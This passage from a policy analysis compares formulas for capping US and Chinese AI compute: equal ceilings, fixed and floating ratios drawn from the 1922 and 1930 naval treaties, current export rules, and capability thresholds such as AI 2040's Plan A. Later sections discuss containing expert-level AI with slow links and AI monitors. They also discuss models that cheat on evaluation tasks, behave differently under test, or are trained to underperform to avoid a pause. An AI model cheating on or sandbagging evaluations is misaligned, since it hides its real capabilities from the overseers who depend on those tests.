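| 4 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 to 1 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 1 to 1 | 0.0 |

An immediate ceiling of 5 million would force the leader to switch off half its hardware. Under the schedule, it never has more than about 1 million H100-equivalents of working chips idle, because most of the reduction comes from not replacing chips that wear out. But it can't buy new chips for three years unless it retires working ones early to make room. It then has to buy about 4 million in the fifth year alone, when the chips from just before the agreement wear out. A schedule that cut little at first and more later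 would match the aging of the chips better, but the laggard would have to wait longer for visible progress.

The lagging state must obtain 0.8 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents every year, including replacements, to keep up with its limit. If it obtained only 500,000 a year, it would have 2.5 million at the end, half the common ceiling.

Negotiators could change each state's limit by a fixed percentage every year instead of a fixed amount. The leader's limit would fall by 13% a year and the laggard's would rise by 38%. After three years the leader's limit would be 6.6 million and the laggard's 2.6 million, compared with 7 million and 3.4 million under fixed amounts. Fixed amounts allow both states more compute during the transition and narrow the ratio sooner, so the laggard in particular should prefer them.

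A government can withdraw partway through the agreement. If it collapsed after three years, the laggard would have 3.4 times its original compute but still less than half as much as the leader. The laggard would worry that the leader might withdraw before the last steps, and the leader would worry that it was giving up its lead for a promise. They could reduce both risks by making each step depend on inspectors confirming that the previous one was complete, including that the leader had delivered any chips it owed. New START set one deadline rather than yearly limits and let each side choose its own pace.

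### Whether headroom authorizes a build-up

Opponents of an equal ceiling can argue that it invites the weaker state to arm. General Brown's plans in 1974 give this worry some basis. The White House (1974) replied that the Vladivostok ceilings were well below the force levels it would otherwise have expected over the following ten years. Even a ceiling that permits growth may therefore lead to less growth than having no ceiling.

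The reply works well for total compute. Without a deal, the invented pair would have a combined 88 million H100-equivalents after three years. A ceiling of 10 million each would reduce that total to 18 million, and a ceiling of 3 million each would reduce it to 6 million.

For the laggard alone, the reply becomes true only after some years. Under a ceiling of 10 million chips, the laggard has 8 million after three years, the same as it would without a deal. After five years it has 10 million instead of 32 million. Like the defense of SALT I, the reply also depends on a forecast of what the laggard would have built, and American officials who expect export controls to hold China back will make a lower forecast.

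Their objection is stronger because an equal ceiling might come with a right to buy chips. Without a deal, a laggard that can get only 500,000 H100-equivalents a year would have 2.3 million after three years. If a deal let it buy all the chips it could use, it might have 8 million. In that case the agreement really would have authorized a build-up, and the leader would have supplied the chips.

American skeptics care about this shift more than about the total. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that China knows it is behind, so it benefits on net from slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* warns that if the United States limits its own AI firms, other nations can catch up or overtake it. A ceiling at the leader's holding lets the laggard catch up, since the leader stands still for years while the laggard grows,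 but it prevents overtaking as long as inspectors can find hidden chips.

Negotiators could limit the build-up by setting the ceiling slightly above what the laggard could have reached without an agreement. In the example with limited supply, a ceiling of 3 million H100-equivalents would let the laggard add only 500,000 to the 2.5 million it would have had anyway. But the leader would have to give up 7 million, and raising the ceiling to let it keep another million would also allow the laggard another million.

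## Fixed ratios

A ratio rule sets the leader's cap at a fixed multiple of the laggard's cap, or CL = r × CF. The rule is an equal ceiling when r is 1, and a freeze when the caps match what the two states already hold. A ratio between 1 and the current one gives the laggard a larger share than it has today but keeps the leader ahead.

A fixed ratio does not by itself limit how much compute the states can hold. A ratio of 10 to 1 allows caps of 10 million and 1 million H100-equivalents, but also caps of 1 billion and 100 million. Negotiators must also choose the totals or specify which state's holdings determine the other's cap.

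### Fixed totals and floating limits

An agreement with fixed totals sets a compute cap for each state, and each stops building when it reaches its own. A floating ratio instead caps the laggard at a share of whatever the leader holds at the time and does not limit the leader.

In the invented example, a floating 10 to 1 ratio has no effect. Both states double their stocks every year, so the laggard's cap rises as fast as the stock it would have built anyway, and the gap still grows from 9 million to 72 million in three years. The rule would have an effect only if the laggard grew faster than the leader, and then it would keep the laggard from catching up.

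The two states could also make a floating ratio bind in both directions, so that the leader may never hold more than ten times as much compute as the laggard. Neither could then add chips unless the other did, so they would have to grow in agreed steps. A leader that can build faster would be unlikely to give its rival a veto over its growth.

### A fixed 5 to 3

Suppose the two states choose a fixed ratio of 5 to 3, with caps of 5 million and 3 million. The leader has to give up half its hardware and the laggard may triple its own. Once both are at their caps, the gap is 2 million instead of 9 million. The same ratio with other totals produces very different deals, in millions of H100-equivalents:

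| Leader's cap | Laggard's cap | Leader's headroom | Laggard's headroom | Gap between the caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1 | −8.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 3 | −5 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 20 | 12 | 10 | 11 | 8 |

For every extra million the leader gets, the laggard gets 600,000, so higher totals give the laggard more compute but also widen the absolute gap. The laggard should ask for high totals if it mainly wants AI services for its own economy, and for low totals if it mainly fears what the leader could do with a large advantage.

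Permission to triple its stock is of limited use to a laggard. If it kept doubling its stock, it would reach its cap in under two years and then have to stop. If it could get only 500,000 a year, it would never reach the cap, and the actual ratio would settle at 2 to 1.

The leader still gives up far more, though it could make nearly all of the cut within four years by not replacing chips that wear out.

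### How the naval powers reached 5 to 5 to 3

The best-known fixed ratio is in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States and Japan had begun large shipbuilding programs during the First World War and continued them afterward, and Britain had to try to match them. President Warren Harding's administration invited the naval powers to meet in Washington in November 1921.

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the Washington Conference by proposing that the powers build no capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years, and scrap those under construction and some already afloat. The total tonnage of American, British and Japanese capital ships would then stay at a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. According to *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021), an entry in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, Hughes's plan became a reference point for the rest of the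 negotiations.

The Japanese delegation disputed the count of existing ships and claimed that the actual strengths of Britain, the United States and Japan were in the ratio 147 to 100 to 70.5. By that count Britain gave up more relative strength than Japan did, yet it accepted the main lines of the plan. Britain expected to fall to third place if the naval race continued, and under the treaty it would have equality with the United States. The treaty also set no limit on total cruiser tonnage, and Britain needed cruisers to protect its long sea routes.

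Japan wanted 70% of the American tonnage. Its navy had calculated that it needed at least that much to win a war in the western Pacific, close to its own bases. The US Navy had concluded much the same, which is why the American delegation held out for 60%. According to a U.S. Naval Institute history of the treaties, American code-breakers were also reading Japanese cables, which confirmed press reports from Tokyo about what it would take to get Japan to agree to 60%.

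The powers agreed on these limits for capital ships, as EBSCO, a reference publisher, lists them:

| Country | Total tonnage | Share of the American limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% |
| Britain | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% |

No ship could exceed 35,000 tons. At 70%, Japan would have had another 52,500 tons, or one and a half ships of the maximum size. Both navies thought such a small margin could decide a war.

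Japan's chief delegate, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60% over the protests of his officers. He argued that Japan needed good relations with the United States and could not afford a naval arms race. He also saw that the treaty would shrink the American fleet, as the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* points out.

In return he obtained Article XIX, under which the United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to expand their fortifications and naval bases on specified Pacific islands. An American fleet crossing the ocean would have no strong forward bases for resupply, so it would reach Japanese waters weaker. Japan also kept the battleship *Mutsu*, which the original plan would have scrapped.

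Article XIX compensated Japan without changing the ratio. A compute agreement could do something similar, for instance by letting the laggard buy chipmaking equipment that the leader now withholds. But the naval ratio is a poor guide to the right ratio for compute. Japan claimed to have about 70% of American strength and settled for 60%. A state with 10% of the leader's compute would gain a great deal from a 60% ratio, and the leader would make nearly all of the concessions.

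### Cruisers and the London treaty of 1930

The Washington treaty capped the total tonnage of capital ships and aircraft carriers, but not of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. The powers then shifted their competition to cruisers, especially 10,000-ton ships with 8-inch guns.

In 1927 the three largest naval powers met in Geneva to limit these smaller ships but failed to agree. The Americans wanted to apply the 10 to 10 to 6 ratio to them. Britain insisted on keeping more cruisers than anyone else, and the Japanese navy wanted 70% rather than 60%. Just before the talks, an American admiral threatened Japan with an arms race backed by his country's "unlimited wealth" if it refused the American ratio.

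The powers tried again in London in 1930, during the Depression, when all three governments wanted to save money. US Senator David Reed and Japanese Ambassador Tsuneo Matsudaira worked out a compromise with several ratios. Japan was allowed 69.75% of American strength in smaller warships overall, but only a little over 60% in heavy cruisers, which both navies thought essential in battle. The United States also agreed not to complete its last heavy cruisers until 1938, so Japan would have 72.2% of American heavy-cruiser strength in 1935, and its share would then decline.

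This schedule let the Japanese government say that its navy would be above 70% for some years, even though the final limit was lower. A compute agreement could do the same by delaying the date when the leader may fill its cap. But the weaker side's position would then get worse every year, so it would have a reason to leave before the leader reaches its cap.

In Tokyo the compromise set off a fierce dispute. Admiral Katō Kanji, the navy's chief of staff, demanded a clear 70% in cruisers. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi replied that failure in London could start a race that Japan could not win. He needed the emperor's help to get the treaty approved. Six weeks later a gunman shot Hamaguchi, who eventually died of the wound. Over the next few years Katō's faction drove the treaty's supporters out of influential posts in the navy.

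### Why the naval ratio ended

In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. It now wanted a "common upper limit", meaning equal ceilings for the three largest navies. The United States and Britain refused, and on 15 January 1936 the Japanese delegates walked out of a second conference in London.

Many contemporaries and later historians blamed the Japanese admirals, who ignored warnings from diplomats and generals about a new arms race. Civilian leaders had just survived an attempted coup and did not dare oppose the admirals. The U.S. Naval Institute's history accepts much of this but also blames Washington and London. Neither sent its most senior ministers to the second London conference, though both had done so in 1930, and each had other plans ready in case the talks failed.

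The same history gives the most weight to changed circumstances. In the 1920s governments believed that cutting military spending would help their economies, but by the mid-1930s they believed the opposite. Years of bargaining had also turned tonnage into a measure of national status. The 60% limit began as an estimate of what each navy needed in battle, but by 1936 Japan regarded it as a mark of inferiority.

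This last explanation matters most for compute, because it suggests that an unequal ratio can become harder to accept even if nobody breaks it. It also fits Japan's final demand, because 70% would have met the admirals' own calculated need if they had cared only about winning a battle near home.

Historians also disagree about who gained from the treaty. The American naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison thought it had left Guam and the Philippines defenseless and that the United States would have been better off without it. Japanese historians writing after the war concluded that the treaty had been good for Japan, since the country had prospered and grown relatively stronger while the limits lasted. The R Street Institute cites the treaty as an argument against formal AI limits because, in its view, the treaty favored the party willing to leave it.

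That argument is too strong. Much of the damage Morison described came from the ban on fortifying islands, which was Japan's compensation for accepting the ratio. The United States also had time to respond. Two years before the walkout, Congress had approved more than a hundred ships and a thousand aircraft. American and British leaders expected to win any race that followed because their countries had more industry. A leader in compute would be in a similar position as long as it kept its chip supply, but it would have less time to respond because data centers are much faster to build than battleships.

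### The proposal to hold China to 10%

Current American policy also uses ratios, but the United States sets them without China's agreement, and they do not limit American compute.

In August 2025 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025), proposed two limits in a letter to the commerce secretary. American firms could sell China only chips slightly better than the best China can make in commercial quantities, and China's total computing power could not exceed 10% of America's.

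China's total would include the chips it makes and buys. Each year the intelligence agencies would assess China's chip industry, and officials would use the assessment to estimate the total and decide how many export licenses to grant. As Phillips-Robins and Tan describe the rule, sales stop when the American lead falls below 10 to 1 and resume when it rises above that.

This is a floating ratio, so the gap between the two countries grows with the American stock. Moolenaar intends this, and his letter calls for an "overwhelming and ever-widening gap". If the American stock doubled from 16 million H100-equivalents to 32 million, China's allowance would rise from 1.6 million to 3.2 million, and the gap would grow from 14.4 million to 28.8 million.

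Under this rule, China could not at first increase its total by making more chips. If its factories produced an extra 100,000 H100-equivalents, American officials would license 100,000 fewer. But once Chinese production alone exceeded the allowance, the United States could no longer enforce the limit by cutting exports. An agreed ratio would not have this weakness, because China itself would have promised to stay within the limit.

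Whether the rule would allow any sales today depends on whose estimate officials use. If the ratio is about 7 to 1, as Epoch AI estimates, China would have 14% of the American total and sales would end immediately. If the ratio is 12 to 1, the top of Phillips-Robins and Tan's range, and the American stock is 16 million, China would have about 1.3 million and could buy roughly 270,000 more.

Moolenaar moved to a narrower rule in April 2026, when he introduced the SCALE Act, House of Representatives' *H.R. 8306* (2026), which went to the Committee on Foreign Affairs. It would allow exports of chips with up to 110% of the performance of China's best mass-produced chip, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act to Create Objective Chip Export Standards*. Officials can test one chip much more easily than they can add up a country's holdings. But a limit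 on each chip's performance would let China buy any number of permitted chips, which is the problem the 10% limit was meant to solve.

### Half of American H200 sales

The other ratio is already in American regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, provides for case-by-case review of applications to sell China the Nvidia H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. The bureau previously presumed that it would refuse such applications.

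For each product, an exporter must show that the computing power it sends to China and Macau is no more than half of what American customers have received since the product went on sale. It must also show that the exports will not delay American orders. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples of the chips before shipment.

Like the 10% proposal, the 50% limit changes over time, but it is based on a much smaller quantity, the number of H200s sold to American customers. Sales of newer Blackwell chips to those customers do not raise the number of H200s that China may buy, so the allowance will stop growing as American buyers move to newer chips. The rule also does not count Chinese production or smuggled chips, so it does not fix the ratio between the two countries' total compute.

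Critics object mainly to the size of the allowance. Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate it at up to 2 million H200s, and a forum post, *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China*, at about 900,000. The post compares this with Huawei's output for 2026, which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts at 390,000 H200-equivalents, the average of several estimates. Even the lower allowance would roughly triple the supply China could expect from Huawei that year. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy also concludes, in *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, that sales within the limit would dramatically improve China's capabilities.

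The limit would narrow the gap much more if BIS applied it to every new chip. In the invented example, the leader adds 10 million H100-equivalents in the first year, so the laggard could buy 5 million. If it did, the two would hold 20 million and at least 6 million, and the ratio would have fallen from 10:1 to 3.3:1 or less. Phillips-Robins and Tan would lower the percentage if the United States began to approve more powerful chips.

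Supporters of the sales have a goal other than limiting China's total compute. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that selling H200s under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

So far China appears to have bought much less than the rule allows. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter that ended in October 2026, then announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China, where the government restricts imports to encourage companies to use domestic processors.

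A state that is trying to build its own chip industry may leave part of its allowance unused, at least when filling it means buying from its rival. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Beijing's import policy explains the weak sales better than a lack of demand does, since Chinese companies seem to want the chips. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

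The H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy in early December 2026. By then, congressional leaders had agreed to add the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, so BIS could not soon extend the 50% limit to them.

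### Errors in the leader's count

Under a floating ratio, an error in counting the leader's stock changes the laggard's cap by the same percentage. It changes the amount the laggard may buy by a much larger percentage, because that amount is the cap minus the stock the laggard already has, or L/r − F.

Suppose the ratio is 8 to 1, near the level that Phillips-Robins and Tan recommend. The leader really has 10 million H100-equivalents and the laggard 1 million. The laggard's purchases then depend on the count as follows, in millions:

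| Leader's stock as counted | Error | Laggard's cap | Laggard may buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −20% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 9 | −10% | 1.13 | 0.13 |
| 10 | none | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 11 | +10% | 1.38 | 0.38 |
| 12 | +20% | 1.50 | 0.50 |

Overcounting the leader's compute by 20% doubles the amount the laggard may buy, and undercounting it by 20% stops the laggard from buying any more. Errors in counting the laggard's own compute matter too. If it secretly had another 250,000, it would already be at its true cap but could still buy 250,000 more.

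Errors this large are quite possible. The two estimates of the H200 allowance, 2 million and 900,000, imply that American customers had received 4 million and 1.8 million H200s respectively. Nvidia should know the true figure, but nobody could look up the equivalent figure for a whole country.

China's allowance can also depend heavily on the unit used to count compute. Moolenaar's letter says American companies were deploying around 14 million AI chips in 2025, so a 10% share of that year's additions would give China 1.4 million chips. Epoch AI's world total and growth rate, with an American share of 72%, imply that the United States added about 6.6 million H100-equivalents that year, which would give China 660,000. Both estimates of American additions could be right, since many AI chips are weaker than an H100.

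Phillips-Robins and Tan warn that a yearly estimate makes such errors worse. Officials would use a wrong estimate to approve or block a whole year of orders, and chips sold by mistake would keep working for years after the correction. Intelligence agencies are also not well equipped for this kind of commercial analysis. More frequent estimates would help, as would spreading licenses over the year so that officials could stop issuing them when new information arrived.

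Phillips-Robins and Tan advise officials to set a cautious ratio if the main danger is selling too many chips, and a looser one if it is losing harmless sales. A government can make that choice if it sets the ratio alone, but in an agreement, the laggard would object to any margin for error that reduced its own allowance.

An agreed floating ratio would also give the leader a reason to hide chips. A leader that concealed a million H100-equivalents would keep them and lower the laggard's cap by 100,000 at a ratio of 10 to 1, or by 600,000 at 5 to 3. With fixed totals, hiding chips would not lower the laggard's cap.

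## Limits on what AI systems can do

A capability threshold bars both states from training or deploying any system that scores above a set level on certain tests, whatever hardware they own. Negotiators have to agree on what to test, how to test it and what score is too high. Inspectors would still need to know where the chips are, because a state could train an undeclared model on hidden ones.

A capability threshold limits dangerous capabilities directly. A compute cap treats two models trained with the same compute alike, even though they can differ greatly in what they can do.

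### From choosing the tests to raising the limit

The parties must first decide which capabilities to treat as dangerous. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a list for American law in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), a summary of the essay, he wants outside testers to examine frontier models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government to be able to block unsafe releases.

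Two rival states could start from the same list, but they would find some items easier to limit than others. Neither gains much from a public chatbot that helps novices make a biological weapon. Both want cyber capabilities for their own armed forces, so they would be giving something up by limiting them. Automated AI research matters most to the race between them, because a system that can do it can help build its own successor.

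The next step is to test models during training, because a finished model above the limit already exists and can be stolen. Developers have to stop below the limit by a margin that covers the progress between tests and the error in the tests. Suppose the limit is 100 points, each doubling of training compute adds 5 points, and a test can understate the true score by up to 3. If inspectors test once per doubling, a developer has to pause at 92. Testing twice as often would let it continue to 94.5. Real capabilities do not rise this smoothly, so the margin would have to be wider.

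At the pause level, the developer stops training and locks the model away but could still sell an earlier version. Inspectors have to confirm that the model they tested is the one the developer trained, that the test results are genuine, and that no other data center is training an undeclared model.

Crossing a capability threshold could trigger measures other than a pause. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, suggest setting thresholds for automated AI research. Once a model exceeds one, companies would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. This is easier on industry than a ban, but it is hard for one government to check the incentives another offers its own companies. They are also not certain that the benefits of slowing development outweigh the drawbacks.

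Last, the two states must decide together when to raise the limit. If both must consent, the state that has reached the limit will usually want to raise it, while the state below it has a reason to wait until it has caught up. Keeping the limit fixed until both agree therefore favors the state that is behind. The leader does better if the limit rises on a schedule unless someone shows a danger. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* lists who sets capability thresholds among the questions that a shared fear of AI does not settle.

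The United States and China could start with steps well short of a treaty. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them.

### Plan A

Plan A is the most detailed scheme built on a capability threshold. The AI Futures Project presented it in July 2026 in *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario by six writers, including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. They describe it as a recommendation, not a prediction. They think superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, and they want to delay it until 2040.

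The United States and China first station auditors in chip factories to follow new chips to licensed buyers, while investigators trace existing chips through customer records. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed some of the scenario's text, the project estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips. Owners then move the chips to declared data centers, or "whitesites", which the other country's auditors may inspect. Monitoring equipment shows both governments what the machines are doing. This equipment does not exist yet and would take one or two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, say it would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center.

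Each country regulates its own companies, without a world regulator, and the other countries can check the results. Companies must also publish how they train their models, though customers' conversations stay private.

ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese report on the scenario, gives the timetable:

| Period | What happens in Plan A |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to stop developing new models for a time; existing models keep running |
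| By 2030 | Most countries have joined a consortium that manages AI development |
| 2030–35 | Capabilities rise in stages, but no higher than the best human experts |
| 2035–39 | The ceiling stays where it is while researchers work on making AI safe |
| From 2040 | The parties relax the rules if they have confirmed safety, and development continues to superintelligence |

From the early 2030s, existing companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek train stronger models in the monitored data centers. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and rate, and anyone in the world may use the resulting systems.

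The authors chose this level for the pause because systems about as able as the best human experts are close enough to today's that present safety methods might mostly work. If those methods fail, the operators would rely on containment. The data centers' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behavior. The authors do not think this would contain a superintelligence. They want to use enormous numbers of the expert-level systems to work out how to build one safely.

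The length of the pause is less clear. Rodriguez and Cox report that it can continue indefinitely if the safety problem remains unsolved. But Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons for finishing within a decade or two, including the 1.5% of chips that inspectors might miss. The project calculates that a secret program using those chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. An indefinite pause would eventually last longer than that, so the parties would have to keep finding hidden chips throughout.

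If the Plan A deal breaks down, Kokotajlo wants the parties to destroy the data centers built after it took effect, so that a new race starts with about as much compute as there was before the deal. The scenario calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

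### Plan A and national shares of compute

Plan A promises China a tie in AI capabilities. Neither Astral Codex Ten's account nor Kokotajlo's description in the interview mentions a promise of equal compute, or of a fixed share of compute for either country. ITmedia reports that the plan would spread compute and robot production to third countries to prevent a monopoly, but gives no percentages.

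The scenario's nearest equivalent to a compute rule is a limit on economic growth. By the early 2030s, nations use a cap-and-trade system for compute to hold growth to one doubling a year. Under such a system, governments issue a limited number of permits, which holders may sell. The system's effect on the two states depends on who receives the permits at the start.

Suppose the leader has 10 million H100-equivalents, the laggard has 1 million, and the permits let their combined total double every year. After three years the total is 88 million, of which 77 million is new. If each state receives permits in proportion to what it already holds, they end with 80 million and 8 million, as they would without a deal. If they split the new permits equally, they end with 48.5 million and 39.5 million, or 1.2 to 1. The leader could still buy permits from the laggard and restore much of its advantage.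 A cap-and-trade system therefore needs one of the allocation formulas that a capability threshold seemed to make unnecessary.

The destruction rule also affects the two states differently. If the deal failed after those three years and both states destroyed everything they had added, they would return to 10 million and 1 million, however they had divided the permits. The laggard would keep the published research but lose all its progress in catching up on hardware. It would therefore have more to lose from a collapse under an equal split than under a proportional one, and the leader would have less reason to fear a collapse.

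### The same ceiling with unequal hardware

Even if both states have equally capable systems, the leader can run more of them. If one copy at the ceiling needs 10 H100-equivalents, the leader can run a million copies and the laggard 100,000. If hardware is not capped and each state's stock doubles every year, after three years the leader can run 8 million copies and the laggard 800,000.

The leader would probably reach the ceiling first. Suppose a system at the ceiling takes 10^28 FLOP to train. If each state used all its hardware at 40% of its rated 16-bit speed, the leader would need 29 days and the laggard 289. The leader would be the only one at that level for about 260 days, and it could gain a similar advantage each time the ceiling rose. A capability threshold alone would not reduce this advantage, but Plan A does so by making companies publish their methods and opening the finished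 systems to everyone.

Once the ceiling stops rising, the gap in quality closes, because the laggard keeps approaching a level that the leader is not allowed to pass. It may close slowly, since Kokotajlo thinks Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so that slowing the United States also slows China. Publishing the research should help the laggard more than the pause itself does.

After that, the states compete on how many systems they can run and what they do with them. Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. If they started out the same size, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years. The example is extreme, but it explains why Plan A limits growth and confines the fastest-growing industries to zones that all parties monitor. Plan A evidently does not rely on equal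 capabilities alone to prevent an arms race.

### How far the tests can be trusted

A capability threshold is only as reliable as the measurement behind it, and two reasonable scoring methods could give very different results for the same model. One possible measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Suppose a model cheats on some tasks, and its time horizon is 10 hours if testers count those attempts as failures but 240 hours if they count them as successes.

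If a treaty set the limit at a 40-hour working week, that model would be well within it by the first figure and far above it by the second. The second figure is 24 times the first, or more than four and a half doublings. Fist and colleagues say AI capabilities in software development double every seven months. At that rate, the gap between the two scoring methods equals more than two and a half years of progress. If capabilities doubled every four months, it would still equal a year and a half.

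Cheating is particularly hard to score because there are reasonable arguments for counting it as a failure and for counting it as a success. A model that gets around a task instead of solving it has not shown the skill the task was meant to measure. But it may have shown another skill that the parties have more reason to fear, such as finding a weakness in the testers' software.

The software around a model can also affect its score. Suppose a model scores 63 points with the testers' standard setup and 100 with its developer's own software for managing the information the model has in view. The lower score may be fairer for comparing models if testers use the same setup for all of them. The higher score is more relevant to a treaty limit, since anyone with access to that software could get the same performance. If the tests in the earlier example could understate a score by 37 points instead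 of 3, a developer would have to pause at 58 rather than 92.

Models may also behave differently under test than in ordinary use.

A ceiling on what AI systems can do would give developers a reason to aim for low test scores. Today they advertise high ones, so outsiders mainly worry about inflated results. Under a ceiling, a company could avoid a pause by training its model to do badly on the tested tasks, or by withholding its best software from the testers. Even without cheating, a ceiling can only hold back the abilities that its tests measure. A critic in the AI Futures Project's online discussion describes an Indian company that publishes a training dataset meant to make its model smoother to use. Academics notice that the model seems smarter, but standard benchmarks hardly show it, and other companies copy the method before regulators have reached a view. The critic doubts that rules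 of this kind could slow progress more than twofold, though that figure is a guess.

Another participant argues that fear of AI would not make the states obey a capability ceiling, because however low they set it, each could still gain power by secretly going a little above it. The same is true of a compute cap, but a small excess is harder to detect in a test score than in a count of chips.

The parties could reduce these problems by letting each side choose its own testers, keeping some of the tests secret, and using the highest score that any tester obtains. The model that cheats would then be given a horizon of 240 hours. This is the safest choice, but the burden falls first on the state nearest the limit. The other state would gain from insisting on the harshest scoring for as long as it was behind.

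### Compute caps as a backstop

Supporters of capability thresholds can reply that the tests do not have to work alone. Amodei's proposal already uses compute to decide which models need testing. An agreement could add a second and higher compute limit that no training run may pass, however well its model does on the tests. With the thresholds of 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP that Aguirre uses for licensing and for a ban, the combined rule would work like this:

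| Training compute | Tests put the model below the pause level | Tests would put it above the pause level |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^25 FLOP | No routine testing; the developer may deploy | A violation, but probably an undetected one |
| 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP | The developer may continue and deploy | The developer stops and locks the model away |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | Banned | Banned |

The two limits cover different failures. If testers underestimate a model, the upper compute limit still stops the developer from making it much larger. If a developer gets dangerous capabilities from less compute, the tests can catch a model that the compute limit would have allowed. The system is weakest in the top row, where a very efficient model might never be tested. Spot checks on smaller models would help, but they would require many more inspections.

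The parties could also fall back on the upper limit on training compute if they disagreed about a result, because inspectors can work out a run's compute from the chips used and the hours they ran, without deciding what counts as cheating. But the two limits would have to rise together. If the states raised the capability ceiling and left training at 10^27 FLOP, compute might become the real constraint, and a state that wanted to delay could veto either increase.

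Neither limit restricts the number of copies, so an agreement meant to reduce inequality would also need a stock cap. If each copy uses 10 H100-equivalents, caps of 10 million and 6 million H100-equivalents would allow 1 million and 600,000 copies. Equal caps would allow equal numbers of copies once the state with less compute had built up to its cap. A stock cap would also partly answer Forethought's objection that hardware built up during a pause makes a later collapse more dangerous. The Plan A* variant goes further and makes chips the main thing to control.

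Kokotajlo has suggested a milder limit for domestic policy, under which companies could use only, for example, 20% of their compute for research and development and would have to use the rest to serve customers. Applied to both states in the example, it would leave the leader 2 million H100-equivalents for research and the laggard 200,000. Training the 10^28 FLOP system would then take the leader 145 days and the laggard about four years if neither added chips. The rule would slow both states by the same factor, but it would lengthen the period when only the leader has a system at the ceiling from 260 days to more than three and a half years. The laggard would have good reason to demand a larger research share for itself, or access to the leader's finished systems in the meantime.

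## How chip growth and better algorithms change each formula

A limit on AI hardware gets looser every year because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Chips also improve, which loosens any limit written in chips or megawatts and affects how soon a state can use up its headroom.

### Growth in hardware

World AI compute grew 2.6-fold in the latest year for which Epoch AI has figures. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the AI chip performance a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a state that spends the same amount on chips each year gets 1.4 times as much computing power for its money after one year and 2.8 times as much after three. Most of the recent growth must therefore come from higher spending, which an agreement can stop more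 easily than it can stop chips from improving.

Chinese production is much harder to estimate. Figures for Huawei's 2025 output, for example, differ by a factor of four. On average, analysts expect Huawei to make 390,000 H200-equivalents in 2026. If it kept up that rate and its chips lasted five years, it could sustain a stock of about 2 million H100-equivalents. That is two-thirds of a 3 million ceiling, or a fifth of a 10 million ceiling.

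### Growth in algorithmic efficiency

Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by how much less compute it takes each year to train a model to the same level. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute required halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly 3x a year (95% interval roughly 1.8x to 5.3x). The paper covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a language model learns from a large body of text.

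A later estimate is about 6x a year, with a range from 1x (no gain at all) to 50x. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability and fitted this equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

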